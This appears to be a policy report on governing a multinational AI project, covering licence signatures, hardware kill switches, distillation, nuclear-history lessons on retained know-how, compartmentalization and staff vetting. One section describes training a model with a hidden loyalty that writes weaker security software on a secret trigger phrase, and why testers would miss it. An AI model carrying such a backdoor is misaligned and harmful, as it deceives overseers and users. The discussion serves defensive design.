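A project can require several members to sign the licence that keeps its machines running. If the machines need *m* signatures out of six, then 7 − *m* refusals stop them. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a signature from any one of a group of major states, so that no government can disable a chip without the consent of the rest. However, a member of that group could then sign for itself and keep using machines it had seized. Requiring all six signatures would prevent this, but it would also let any member stop every data centre.

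Requiring four signatures would be a better rule for the worked project. After leaving, A would need three allies to run the seized machines, while the five remaining members could license the machines in B and C. They would also have to remove A from the list of signatories, because otherwise A would need only two allies to stop the others' machines.

The devices would need protection against their own makers. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip does. Tampering would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. Aarne and Petrie add that rival blocs could each supply a checking processor and require the two to agree, so that a hidden flaw in one would not be enough to defeat the checks.

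They also propose testing a random sample of finished devices. Testing one in a thousand would give a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, which is useful against a host that wants to keep a whole data centre running. But a thief may need only one compromised device to extract a model, and the same test would have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. Hardware controls are therefore likely to become useful against a lock-out before they are reliable enough to prevent theft.

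None of this is ready for use between states. Ansari classifies joint cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, with no prototype. Nobody has settled who should hold the keys or what happens when a signatory fails to respond. Hardware off-switches still need research, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such controls and another four years to deploy them widely. A joint project would need them only in its own chips, but they might still arrive near the end of a five-year budget.

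*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption is a bigger obstacle to hardware controls than technical feasibility. That may be true of simple licences, which build on security features that chips already have. It is less convincing for controls that have to withstand the government whose companies designed the chip. Four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include shut-off switches, but Finke plans for the more pessimistic case, in which states cannot halt one another's AI development. For now, a designer should plan for that case too, and rely on dispersed sites, foreign inspectors and commercial confidential computing.

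### Copying a model through its outputs

A member can also imitate the model without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Ansari cites research showing that this and related methods can produce comparable capabilities with much less computing than the original training. Before leaving, C could send the joint model millions of questions, store the answers and use them to train a model on its own 20 per cent of the computing. Split keys and sealed chips would not prevent this, because C would only be using the service it had paid for.

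A member could imitate the project's model by training another model on its answers. To make this harder, the project can limit how many answers each member may collect and watch for questions that seem meant to build a training set. Tight limits would also hinder honest users, and a patient member could stay within them by spreading its questions over a year. It would be better to tighten the limits when a member starts asking for relief or gives notice, although by then it may have collected enough answers. The imitation might be weaker than the original, and the member would still need people who knew how to train it.

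## Allowing for the know-how a departing member keeps

Keys and guarded sites can keep files from a departing member, but its researchers will still go home knowing how the project trains its models. The designer has to estimate how much progress the member could make alone with that knowledge, and for how long. Nuclear history is the closest comparison, because governments have several times cut off a partner that had already learned a great deal from them.

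### Three partners that carried on alone

The last column of the table gives the number of years from the end of cooperation to a result the partner achieved without its former supplier.

| Break | What the supplier had shared | What it withheld | Independent result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain, 1946 | Work inside the laboratory that designed the first bombs | Written records and experimental results | Atomic test, October 1952 | 6 |
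| Soviet Union and China, 1959–60 | A reactor, factory equipment, training and lectures on an old bomb design | A model bomb with its technical data, and newer designs | Atomic test, October 1964 | 5 from the first refusal, 4 from the recall of specialists |
| Canada and India, 1974 | A research reactor, two power reactors (one unfinished) and training | Further parts and help | Large research reactor, August 1985 | 11 |

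The McMahon Act of 1946 ended American cooperation with Britain on the atomic bomb. More than twenty British scientists had worked at the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes how they left their papers behind and then helped to write a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's parts and explain its principle, but they knew much less about making it. None of them could make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it, and they had to repeat experiments because the data were in America. Planners in 1944 had expected a British atomic research centre to need fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The bomb worked, although the explosive charges had shrunk unevenly in their moulds and the team had filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

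China received far more equipment than Britain had. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) cites a former head of China's main nuclear institute, who recalled that its staff of nuclear physicists grew from about 60 to 6,000 in two and a half years of Soviet help. In June 1959 Moscow wrote that it would not yet deliver the model bomb it had promised. By 23 August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had left, taking important blueprints with them. Only nine of the 30 industrial projects in the agreements were complete, and another nine closed for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. The Chinese government had allowed eight years to develop a bomb alone, but tested one in little more than five.

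Canada supplied India's CIRUS research reactor, which started up in 1960, and India used plutonium from it in its nuclear test of May 1974. Canada cut off its help only after the test, in response to it, so the evidence of how India managed alone comes from its later reactors. India designed Dhruva, a larger version of CIRUS, and started it in 1985 after ten years of construction, though it did not reach full power until 1988. Indian engineers also developed a series of power reactors from the Canadian design, increasing their output from 220 to 700 megawatts.

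### Does unwritten skill fade?

In a 1995 article reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that weapons knowledge is less durable than most people assume. Much of it is tacit, so if the people who have it retire or die without training successors, a later generation must learn it again by trial and error. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they went as far as to say that the world could to some extent uninvent nuclear weapons.

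MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence is good. The first plans for Los Alamos provided for about 40 people, but the technical staff grew to around 3,000, largely because the physicists had underestimated the engineering problems. American weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to build a copy. The second American weapons laboratory, at Livermore, had access to the files at Los Alamos, yet its first two tests failed. However, Livermore had deliberately chosen a new design, so its failures are weaker evidence about the value of files than they seem.

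The three breaks support only part of this argument. Britain had to learn to do what its scientists had never done themselves, such as handling plutonium in bulk. China had to restart projects when its engineers had not yet mastered the key technology. India had run and helped to build Canadian reactors but still needed a decade to build one of its own, although a shortage of parts or money may explain some of that time. In each case the partner had never acquired the missing skill, so none of the three is an example of a team losing a skill it once had.

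Tacit knowledge fades slowly, and only if people stop working. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats its erosion as one part of deliberately dismantling a weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions. A state that quits a joint AI project to carry on alone would instead keep its team working. Dennis argues in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that missing tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive but is unlikely to stop it, which seems the right view of the nuclear record.

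China also received more personal instruction than MacKenzie and Spinardi believed. They class China's programme among those without extensive contact with experienced bomb designers, and report that the Chinese remembered the Soviet designers as "mute monks". But Shen and Xia cite later recollections that Soviet designers lectured on the bomb's physics, explosive charge and casing, though Moscow forbade them to go beyond a 1951 design. Some of the unwritten knowledge may therefore have reached China before the break. A project should not assume that a short secondment is harmless just because the visitor took no documents home.

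These states might also have succeeded without their partners, but later. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a bomb needed kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tons. *Crucial Helpful Practically Nil* credits this finding with giving Britain more weight in its talks with the Americans. Qian Sanqiang, a leader of China's programme, had studied in Paris for more than a decade, according to the Nuclear Museum. A history from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) argues that Americans who attribute China's bomb mainly to imitation and theft underestimate its capacity to innovate. Spying complicates the British record too, because Fuchs, who worked on Britain's bomb, had taken papers out of Los Alamos.

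Historians therefore disagree about how much the help was worth. Soviet leaders and scientists claimed that it had saved China at least 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects that claim and points to vague or broken Soviet promises. Shen and Xia think that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements. Comparing these states is harder still because they spent time producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and nobody can say how quickly any of them would have designed a bomb if they had started with the material. The record does show that a capable and determined state can recover from a break within about a decade, and that its former partner cannot take the knowledge back.

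### What a state would take from an AI project

More of the know-how can be stored in files in AI than in bomb-making, because a training program runs in much the same way on any cluster of the same chips, whereas a bomb-maker has to cast metal and explosives by hand. The times in the last column of the table below are rough judgements.

| Know-how | Where it is | What a departing member keeps | When it goes out of date |
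|---|---|---|---|
| Training code, settings and recipes for the data | Files | All of it, if its staff made copies | Within about a year |
| Records of experiments, including failures | Files | All of it, if its staff made copies | Slowly, since most dead ends remain dead ends |
| Keeping thousands of chips in step and rescuing a failing run | Teams | What its own staff have practised | With new hardware, or when the team stops training models |
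| Judging which experiments are worth running | A few senior researchers | What its own researchers have learned | Over several years |
| Knowing that a method works at all | Everyone's heads | All of it | Never |

Records of failures may be more valuable than they look. The Soviet bomb team saved considerable effort because it knew that both American designs had worked and could concentrate on one of them. Similarly, a state that knew which of twenty training methods had succeeded would not need to test the other nineteen.

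A team's shared skills depend on practice, which requires chips. In the worked project, C hosts a fifth of the computing and could keep its engineers training models after it left. F's researchers would also leave knowing a great deal, but F hosts no computing, so unless it bought or rented a cluster, their knowledge would soon be out of date. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about skills fading is most relevant to F.

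### How fast the advantage shrinks

Suppose that training methods improve threefold a year, so that each year researchers can reach a given performance with a third of the computing. A state that leaves with today's methods and learns nothing new would need

*3<sup>t</sup>*

times as much computing as the insiders to match them after *t* years. That is three times as much after 12 months and nine times as much after 24.

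A threefold yearly improvement is close to the central estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. The likely range was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly improvement of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. The last two columns of the next table assume that the state can adopt methods from open models as they appear, so it never falls further behind than those models do.

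| Yearly improvement in methods | Extra computing needed after 12 months | After 24 months | Limit if open models trail by 3 months | Limit if they trail by 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 times | 3 times | 9 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 5.3 times | 5.3 times | 28 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |

The two lags are those Abecassis and colleagues gave for open models. They suggest that secret methods alone seldom give a lead of more than several months, which makes a departing member's handicap much smaller than nine or 28. This limit is uncertain because a developer that publishes a model's weights may keep its training method secret, and may have matched the closed models by using more computing or copying their outputs. If governments stopped the publication of advanced models, the limit would disappear and the middle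 columns would be the better guide.

The calculation also assumes that the state's own researchers make no improvements. If they doubled the efficiency of their methods each year while the insiders tripled theirs, the state would need only 1.5 times as much computing after one year and 2.25 times after two. Some improvements may matter only in the very largest training runs, in which case a small state would lose little by missing them.

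In the worked project, C would leave with 20 per cent of the computing and the others would keep 80 per cent, so C would need four times as many chips as it had to match them on the first day. If its methods then stopped improving, it would need 12 times as many after a year and 36 times as many after two, even if the others bought no new chips. C would have little hope of competing at the frontier. A would leave with as much computing as the other five members combined, and its companies would probably improve their methods at least as fast as the others did. The five remaining members might then be the ones whose know-how went out of date.

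These figures measure only how far a state falls behind the leaders. Time protects the project's lead over a former member, but it doesn't make a dangerous ability safe. The bomb design that Soviet lecturers explained in China was years out of date, but the weapon it described could still destroy a city. If a member left with methods that could produce a model skilled at breaking into computer networks, it could still produce that model three years later, probably for less money because chips would have improved.

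### When AI systems do more of the research

If AI systems take over more of the research, more of the know-how will be in files that can be copied. The weights of the model that runs the experiments will hold part of the judgement about what to try next, and its logs will record the lessons from past experiments. A departing member with the weights and the logs would no longer have to rebuild an experienced team, though it would still need chips to run the model and test ideas.

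Suppose that such a model let the remaining members improve their methods ninefold a year, and that C, with the same model but a quarter of their computing, improved its methods threefold. To get the same result, C would need three times as much computing as they would after one year, and nine times as much after two. If C did not have the model and its methods did not improve, it would need nine times as much after one year and 81 times after two. The stolen copy would be far more useful to C than a copy of an ordinary model, which would just go out of date. The growth rates are invented, but the direction of the effect seems right as long as research speed depends on both the model and the chips.

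A member that left without the weights might take less know-how with it than it would today, because its staff would have spent their time supervising AI systems and had less practice doing the work themselves.

The change may be slower than this suggests. Although weapons laboratories put much of their knowledge into computer programs of up to a million lines, their designers insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that nobody could rely on the programs without human judgement. Some designers had a motive to say this, because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. But the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have gained from claiming that the programs were enough, did not claim it. For now, a project's designer should plan for both possibilities by guarding experiment logs as carefully as weights and counting the people who know how to use them.

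### Terms that continue after membership ends

Members can agree when they join that some duties will continue after they leave. Limiting what each member learns leaves less know-how for those duties to cover. Nuclear suppliers have tried several versions, with mixed results.

A promise of peaceful use gave little protection by itself. Canada required India to use the CIRUS reactor only for peaceful purposes, as did the United States, which supplied the heavy water. The international inspection system did not yet exist when they made the deal, and nobody had defined "peaceful". India described its 1974 test as a peaceful nuclear explosion. Members of an AI project should expect the same argument if their treaty forbids only "military" or "harmful" use. A list of specific prohibited acts would be harder to evade. It might forbid a former member to use the project's models to attack computer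 networks, or to train a model above a stated size without telling the other members.

Inspection worked better at the two Canadian power reactors in Rajasthan, where checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency continued after Canada had left. But the inspectors' rights covered only those reactors, not the knowledge that came with them, and India built others of the same general design that it kept closed to inspectors.

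American law has taken the same approach since 1978. A state that receives nuclear equipment under a cooperation agreement must promise to keep it under safeguards for as long as it has the equipment, even if the agreement ends. The United States must also have the right to demand the equipment back if the state explodes a nuclear device. Removing a working reactor from an unwilling country would be difficult, so the right of return probably works better as a threat. An AI project could attach similar conditions to every chip it supplies. Inspectors could then visit C's data centres after C left, count the chips and check C's reports of large training runs, but they could not check what know-how C's researchers had kept.

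It is worth requiring a departing member to return documents, although this does not remove what its people know. Britain's scientists reconstructed the atomic bomb's design without their papers but had to redo the measurements. Departing Soviet specialists removed blueprints from China, but two of the weapons designers left shredded notes on implosion that the Chinese could still read. In an AI project, the closest equivalent to the measurements Britain had to redo is the experiment logs. The project should keep these on its own servers from the start, because a promise to delete copies is almost impossible to check.

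**Continued access in exchange for restraint** gives the former member a reason to comply. Suppose C wants to match a training run on which the insiders spend $1 billion in computing. With methods a year out of date, C would have to spend $3 billion, so access to the project's latest model could save it up to $2 billion. If C could learn from open models six months behind, it would spend about $1.7 billion, and access would save it only $0.7 billion. The project should offer the model as a controlled service, renew the offer every few months and end it if C breaks the terms. It should not teach C the new methods, because C would keep them after a breach.

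The Soviet Union wasted this kind of leverage over China. At first it meant its 1959 refusal to supply a model bomb as a warning, and it kept supplying other military technology. A year later it withdrew all its nuclear specialists. Shen and Xia quote a Soviet embassy secretary who later called the refusal a "blunder", because it came too late to stop China and left Moscow without influence over it. If the remaining members cut off everything on the day C leaves, C has nothing further to lose by ignoring its old promises.

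India eventually accepted such a bargain, but it took more than three decades. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to resume civil trade with India. In return, India separated its civil reactors from its military ones, opened the civil ones to inspectors and promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It kept its weapons, and its military reactors stayed closed to inspectors. Britain's experience set a worse precedent. The United States resumed nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, which suggested to other partners that the way to regain cooperation was to build the weapon alone.

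An offer of access will appeal most to a member that left over money and still wants a good model. It will appeal less to a government that left to pursue military uses the project forbade, since it would have to give up those uses to keep access. Member A would probably refuse the offer because it could train its own successor model, and the five remaining members might soon have to ask A for access.

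## Dividing knowledge among members' teams

A project cannot take back what a departing member's staff have learned, so it has to limit what they learn before the member leaves. Compartmentalization means giving each team only the knowledge it needs for its task. In a joint project, the designer must also decide which countries' staff sit on which team.

AI development divides fairly naturally into six modules.

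| Module | The work | What its staff learn |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collecting, filtering and mixing training material | Which mixtures produce good models |
| Training methods | Designing the model and its main training run | How to get the most from a given amount of computing |
| Post-training | Teaching the trained model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | How to make a raw model useful, and how its safeguards work |
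| Infrastructure | Keeping thousands of chips working together | How to run a very large cluster |
| Evaluation | Testing for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards | Where the model is weak |
| Deployment | Running the finished model for its users | How to serve it cheaply and spot misuse |

### What the British saw of the Manhattan Project

In December 1942 James Conant, a senior scientific adviser to the American bomb programme, proposed telling the British only what would help their own wartime work, which excluded bomb design and plutonium. Wellerstein (2012), in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, quotes Conant's warning that the line between research and development was "nebulous", and that the same people often did both.

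Churchill persuaded Roosevelt to share more. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) set up a committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian, who could share everything with one another and with their close advisers. Researchers could talk freely to those in the other country working on the same part of the problem. The committee would approve exchanges about the design, construction and operation of large plants case by case. Robert Norris, a biographer of General Leslie Groves, argues in a comment on Wellerstein's article that the clause on large plants gave Groves, who ran the project, the wording he needed to withhold information.

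*The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983) describes where the British worked. Nineteen joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, where six of them headed joint groups, but none joined the groups that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy. About 35 worked at Berkeley on separating uranium magnetically, fully integrated with the Americans. Those who worked on gaseous diffusion, another way of enriching uranium, had all left that work by the autumn of 1944. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) claims that Britain sent scientists to every facility, but the only one who went to Hanford, where the reactors made plutonium, seems to have been the physicist James Chadwick, who visited once.

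The exclusion worked where it kept the British away from practical work, as their later trouble with plutonium crucibles showed. It worked less well for ideas, since they learned a good deal about plutonium from colleagues at Los Alamos. It also did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a spy on the British team, because he worked on the bomb himself and compartmentalization cannot keep a secret from someone who needs it for their work.

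Exclusion also caused a quarrel after the war. Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, records that Prime Minister Attlee felt entitled to American help because Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war. President Truman replied that the promised "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science. But Britain was receiving half of the new uranium ore, far more than it needed, while the American programme ran short. The Americans reopened talks in late 1947, largely to get more ore, and the two sides agreed to exchange information in nine areas.

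A member that accepts a narrow role in an AI project gives up some of its ability to carry on alone, as Britain did. It will want to know in advance what it gets in return, and if it feels cheated, it may use whatever else it supplies as leverage.

### Centrifuges in sealed plants

Urenco, which Germany, the Netherlands and Britain founded in 1971, enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. These fast-spinning machines can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) report in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* that agents of Pakistan and Iraq stole the technology in the 1970s and 1980s. The three governments then tightened their protection of it.

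In the early 2000s the French company Areva needed to replace an ageing uranium enrichment plant that used gaseous diffusion, which takes about 50 times as much electricity as centrifuges for the same amount of enrichment. The European Commission's *Case No COMP/M.3099* (2004) describes how Urenco moved its centrifuge research, design and manufacture into a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and sold Areva half of it. Urenco and Areva appoint equal numbers of directors, and either side's directors can veto ETC's budget and business plan. The two parents still compete to sell enrichment.

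The UK Government's *Cardiff Agreement* (2005) contains the treaty under which the four governments supervise ETC. Owning shares in ETC does not give anyone access to classified information. Staff need a security clearance and a reason to know, and citizens of other countries also need approval from all four governments. In return, Urenco and Areva may have as many centrifuges as they certify they need. If a government withdraws, its secrecy duties continue until the parties agree on new ones.

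Hibbs and Rengifo describe the plants in Europe and the United States as "black boxes" because the companies that run them cannot see the technology inside. However, ETC gave some design information to the people who build the machines, to a few people at Urenco's American subsidiary, and to American nuclear regulators, who wanted assurance that Urenco's plant in New Mexico was safe.

The arrangement gave France the enrichment capacity it wanted. Areva planned a plant with a capacity of 7.5 million units of enrichment work a year, and the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* lists the same figure for its successor, Orano, in 2022. The known thefts all came earlier, from people who got inside the programme. Hibbs and Rengifo mention none since the governments tightened security, although they were writing in 2013 and a skilful thief might escape notice. France was also an easy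 test because it already had nuclear weapons and had worked on its own centrifuges, so it had less reason to steal the design than a state without either.

### Six modules and six members

Suppose that in the worked project each member's staff work on the areas where their country is strongest. "Yes" means that a member's staff could carry out the module without help.

| Module | A | B | C | D | E | F |
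|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Yes | — | — | — | — | Yes |
| Training methods | Yes | — | — | — | — | — |
| Post-training | Yes | — | — | — | Yes | — |
| Infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | — | — |
| Evaluation | — | — | — | — | Yes | — |
| Deployment | Yes | Yes | — | — | — | — |

If A left, it would take five of the six modules and could carry on alone once it had hired some testers. The other five members would keep half the computing but have nobody who could design a training run. The audit's total of $83 billion does not reflect this problem, because it includes only the longest delay, and getting new chips would take longer than training a team.

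D would take no know-how with it if it left, but for the same reason it would have little to lose by leaving. If it resented being shut out, it could withhold its chipmaking machines.

If E withdrew, it would take only two modules, but they are a bad combination because its staff would know both how the model's safeguards work and where they fail. The remaining members would also have nobody to test the next model.

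A better division would follow four rules:

- At least two members can carry out each module.
- No member can carry out more than three.
- No member does both post-training and evaluation.
- A and its ally D are never the only two members on a module.

This version satisfies all four:

| Module | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | — | — | — | Yes | — | Yes |
| Training methods | Yes | Yes | — | — | — | — |
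| Post-training | Yes | — | — | — | — | Yes |
| Infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | — | — |
| Evaluation | — | — | Yes | — | Yes | — |
| Deployment | — | Yes | Yes | — | — | — |

A would now leave with three modules, and B could carry out the next training run without A. E would leave with only evaluation, and C's testers could take that over.

The new division also works better when two members leave together. Under the first division, a module would have nobody to do it if A or E left alone, or if any of nine of the 15 possible pairs left. Under the new one, no single departure would have this effect, and only five pairs would, not including A and D.

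The drawback of this improvement is that B now knows the training methods and could take them away. The number of entries marked "Yes" rises from 11 to 13. Giving each module to a single member would minimize what leavers take, but it would make every one of those members irreplaceable. The table also exaggerates how much the project can keep from A. Companies in A already build their own models, so keeping A's staff out of data and deployment hides only the project's particular methods.

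### What the barriers cost

Research suffers when people don't know what others have found. In 1941 the British committee on the bomb gave plutonium a low priority, partly because it doubted its feasibility. Fakley notes that the committee was unaware of the work on plutonium at Berkeley, although the two countries had agreed to cooperate the previous autumn. An American review committee also left out the plutonium bomb, so information can fail to spread even within one country. The two countries later worked apart for eleven years, and Britain spent much of that time working out things the Americans already knew. When they compared their weapons in 1958, they found "remarkably similar" developments.

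Petropoulos and colleagues consider close in-house work essential both for security and for the fast exchange of ideas. Barriers between teams help security but slow that exchange. None of these sources measures how much time is lost, but a designer can work out how much delay the project could tolerate.

If barriers made every task in the worked project take 10 per cent longer, five years of work would take another six months, at a cost of $3 billion. Since secret methods seldom give a lead of more than several months, a project could lose as much time protecting them as a departing member would gain by taking them. It would fall behind outside competitors by that much even if no member left. It makes more sense to put strong barriers around a few things, such as the records of the model's weaknesses and the details of its safeguards, and to let people talk fairly freely about the rest.

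Separate teams also repeat each other's mistakes. Suppose only one of twenty training methods works. A team that tries them in random order will need 10.5 tests on average to find it. Two teams that keep their failures secret will need 21 between them, but about half as many if they share a list of what failed. The project should therefore share failures among all the teams working on the same module, including those from different countries.

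Safety staff have a harder problem, because a fault may come from the way two modules interact. For example, filtering certain documents out of the data might weaken a safeguard that the post-training team relies on, and neither team would see why. ETC had a similar problem when American regulators needed to know more about the centrifuges than the plant's own operators did. For AI, Belfield expects independent evaluators to need controlled access to a model and perhaps to its weights. In a joint project, they would probably also need to see the data and training records.

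AI companies are a poor example of how to keep secrets from insiders. Belfield reported in 2024 that none met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or its own staff from stealing a model. Some may have improved since. Still, the June 2026 order against Anthropic's foreign staff suggests that a government can force a laboratory to divide its staff by nationality, even if it had not planned to.

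### A model that members cannot inspect

The more serious objection is that members won't trust a model if they cannot see how the others made it. They may suspect it has a hidden loyalty, meaning that someone has trained it to secretly serve one state while appearing to serve all of them.

Buyers of centrifuges don't have this worry. A French operator can measure how enriched its uranium is without knowing how the machine works. A model's output is much harder to check. For example, A's staff could train the model to write slightly weaker security software whenever a request contains a particular phrase. If the phrase is eight words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10<sup>32</sup> possibilities, and E's testers would almost certainly never try the right one. In the second version of the table, C, D and E have nobody working on training or post-training, so they would have to rely on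 A, or on B and F, to tell them whether this had been done.

A small mixed inspection team could restore some of that trust. Each member might appoint two inspectors, who could read every module's data, code and experiment logs on the project's premises but not keep copies. The *Quebec Agreement* made a similar exception for its committee members and their advisers. Giving twelve people wide access is much less risky than giving it to twelve hundred. Still, a departing member would take home two inspectors who knew which methods had worked in all six modules, even if they had never practised them.

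The inspectors could repeat a random sample of the training steps to check whether the records had been falsified. If 1 per cent of the steps were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.01 per cent were false, the chance would fall to 3 per cent. A saboteur could also avoid the check by hiding harmful examples in the training data, because every step would still be calculated correctly. The inspectors would therefore have to examine the data too, which may contain billions of documents.

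The members also need to agree on what happens when inspectors object. It seems sensible to let any one member's inspectors delay a model for a few weeks, but to block it only if inspectors from four members agree. B, C, E and F could then stop a suspect model even if A and D defended it.

There is no established way to prove that a model has no hidden loyalty, even with access to its weights and all the records. If A has deemed-export rules like America's, it could block B's inspectors by refusing them a licence. A member could also claim to have found a hidden loyalty as an excuse for leaving, and the others might be unable to disprove the claim.

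### Signs that the division is failing

The division of knowledge is most likely to fail through informal sharing, because people who work together help each other. One sign is that teams stop asking for access to other modules while their joint work continues smoothly, which suggests they are getting the information some other way. The project can also put a harmless but distinctive detail into each module's documents and check whether it appears elsewhere. A little informal sharing may be worth tolerating, since it can show that a barrier is in the wrong place.

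**Shared AI assistants** can undo the division of knowledge without anyone breaking a rule. If a project gives its staff an assistant that can search every document, a researcher from C can ask it how the training team solved a problem and get a good answer. Telling the assistant to keep secrets is poor protection, because users may find ways around the instruction. It should be able to search only what the person asking may read. Training an assistant on all the experiment logs is worse, because the project can't easily remove that knowledge afterwards. Each restricted module therefore needs its own assistant.

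The third thing to watch is who fills the integrating roles, which involve fitting the modules together. If A's staff hold all of them, A will know all six modules, whatever the table shows. Suppose that A supplies 40 per cent of the staff and the project has ten integrators. If nationality played no part in the appointments, the chance of eight or more coming from A would be only about 1 per cent. If that many do come from A, the other members should ask how the project chose its integrators.

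Urenco and Areva dealt with a similar problem by giving their joint venture, ETC, its own factories, patents and employees, so that neither parent company handled the integration. An AI project could likewise employ its integrators directly and limit how many come from any one member. Their home countries might still order them to return.

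## Vetting staff and deciding who stays when their government turns hostile

A member that leaves can order its citizens home, and some of them will not want to go. Others may have been working secretly for their government. The project has to decide whom to hire, what each person may see, what to do on the day relations break down, and what to offer staff who want to stay. It should settle this before it hires anyone, because its later options depend largely on what the employment contracts allow.

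### Two insiders whom vetting missed

Klaus Fuchs, the spy on the British team at Los Alamos, had been a Communist in Germany before he fled to Britain in 1933. According to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, he offered his services to the Soviet Union in 1942, the year before he went to the United States. An interrogator confronted him in December 1949, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. By then he was head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. A book review in the New Statesman (2019) describes how British and American agencies at various stages lacked information about his sympathies, withheld it or misread it.

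A. Q. Khan, who later worked on Pakistan's centrifuges, joined a Dutch contractor of Urenco in 1972. *The Khan Affair* (2021), a summary of a British government file, finds no sign that he arrived intending to steal anything. The file is inconsistent about his security clearance. But the three Urenco governments had to approve any outsider who worked on the centrifuges, and a Dutch security officer never told their joint commission about Khan. His employer let him take documents home to translate.

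India's nuclear test in May 1974 may have prompted A. Q. Khan to offer Pakistan his help. The Carnegie Endowment's chronology (2005) records that he made the offer to Pakistan's prime minister that September. Late that year, he spent 16 days translating documents on the advanced German centrifuges, unsupervised. A check in 1972 could not have detected a decision he made two years later. Nobody reviewed his position after the Indian test.

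The sources disagree about when concerns about A. Q. Khan began. The British file dates them to 1975, when the Dutch removed him from the project. According to Carnegie's chronology, Dutch intelligence was watching him soon after he started, because he kept asking about technical matters outside his own work. Either way, Urenco's other partners were slow to learn of the concerns. In Hansard (1980), a British MP asks why the Dutch had taken four years to tell London.

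*The Khan Affair* also points out that Dutch vetting decided who could read classified papers and was not designed to stop nuclear technology from spreading. A joint AI project would have a similar problem if it relied on its members' security services. F's service can certify that a researcher is loyal to F, but after a break, that loyalty is what worries the other members. The project needs its own vetting office, with staff from several members, and the office should repeat its checks when a person changes jobs or a member's relations with the others get worse.

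### What a screening test can find

Suppose that the worked project has 5,000 staff and that ten of them secretly work for a hostile state. A background check catches 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It finds eight spies and misses two. It also flags 5 per cent of the 4,990 innocent staff, or about 250 people. The chance that a flagged person is a spy is therefore only

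*8 / (8 + 250) = 3 per cent*.

Dismissing everyone the check flags would remove about 31 innocent people for each spy. The check would flag 250 people even if there were no spies, so a long list of suspects is not evidence of a serious problem. Passing the check also proves little, because two of the roughly 4,742 people who pass are spies.

A second check helps if it relies on different evidence. If it is as accurate as the first and the project uses it only on the 258 people already flagged, about six spies and 12 innocent people will still be flagged, so roughly a third of the suspects will be spies. But the project will now miss nearly four spies instead of two. A second check would add much less if it relied on the same incomplete file as the first, as it might have with Fuchs.

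The 80 per cent is an assumption, and nobody can measure the real figure, since undiscovered spies don't appear in the records. Screening is still useful for deciding whom to look at more closely. If each case takes an investigator a week, five or six investigators could review all 258 in a year. Screening can also justify delaying someone's access to the most sensitive work until the review is over, but not dismissing or accusing them. The project has to assume that a few spies have passed every test, and protect its secrets accordingly.

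### Three kinds of employment

A secondee is on loan from a government or another employer. A project employee has an ordinary contract with the project. An international civil servant works under the organisation's own staff rules and may not take instructions from any government. These categories can overlap, since an international organisation may also take officials on loan.

| Status | Ending the job | Immunity | Divided loyalty |
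|---|---|---|---|
| Secondee | The home government can refuse to renew the loan | Depends on the agreement with the host state | High, because the person's career continues at home |
| Project employee | The project, under its contract and the labour law that applies | Usually none | The contract requires loyalty, but no treaty stops the home government from giving orders |
| International civil servant | The project, under its staff rules, with appeal to a tribunal | Usually for official acts, unless the project waives it | Staff may not take a government's instructions, and members promise not to give them |

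Secondment is quick to arrange but leaves the home government with much power. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on loan to the United Nations, asked for asylum in the United States in February 1983 and hoped to keep his UN job. The UN let his contract expire that December. According to a United Nations summary of the case, the UN's staff tribunal held that extending the loan required Soviet consent. The Secretary-General could have offered Yakimetz a new post independent of the loan but was not obliged to. The International Court of Justice let the tribunal's decision stand in 1987. Judge Schwebel dissented, convinced that the UN had never really considered Yakimetz for a permanent post (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*).

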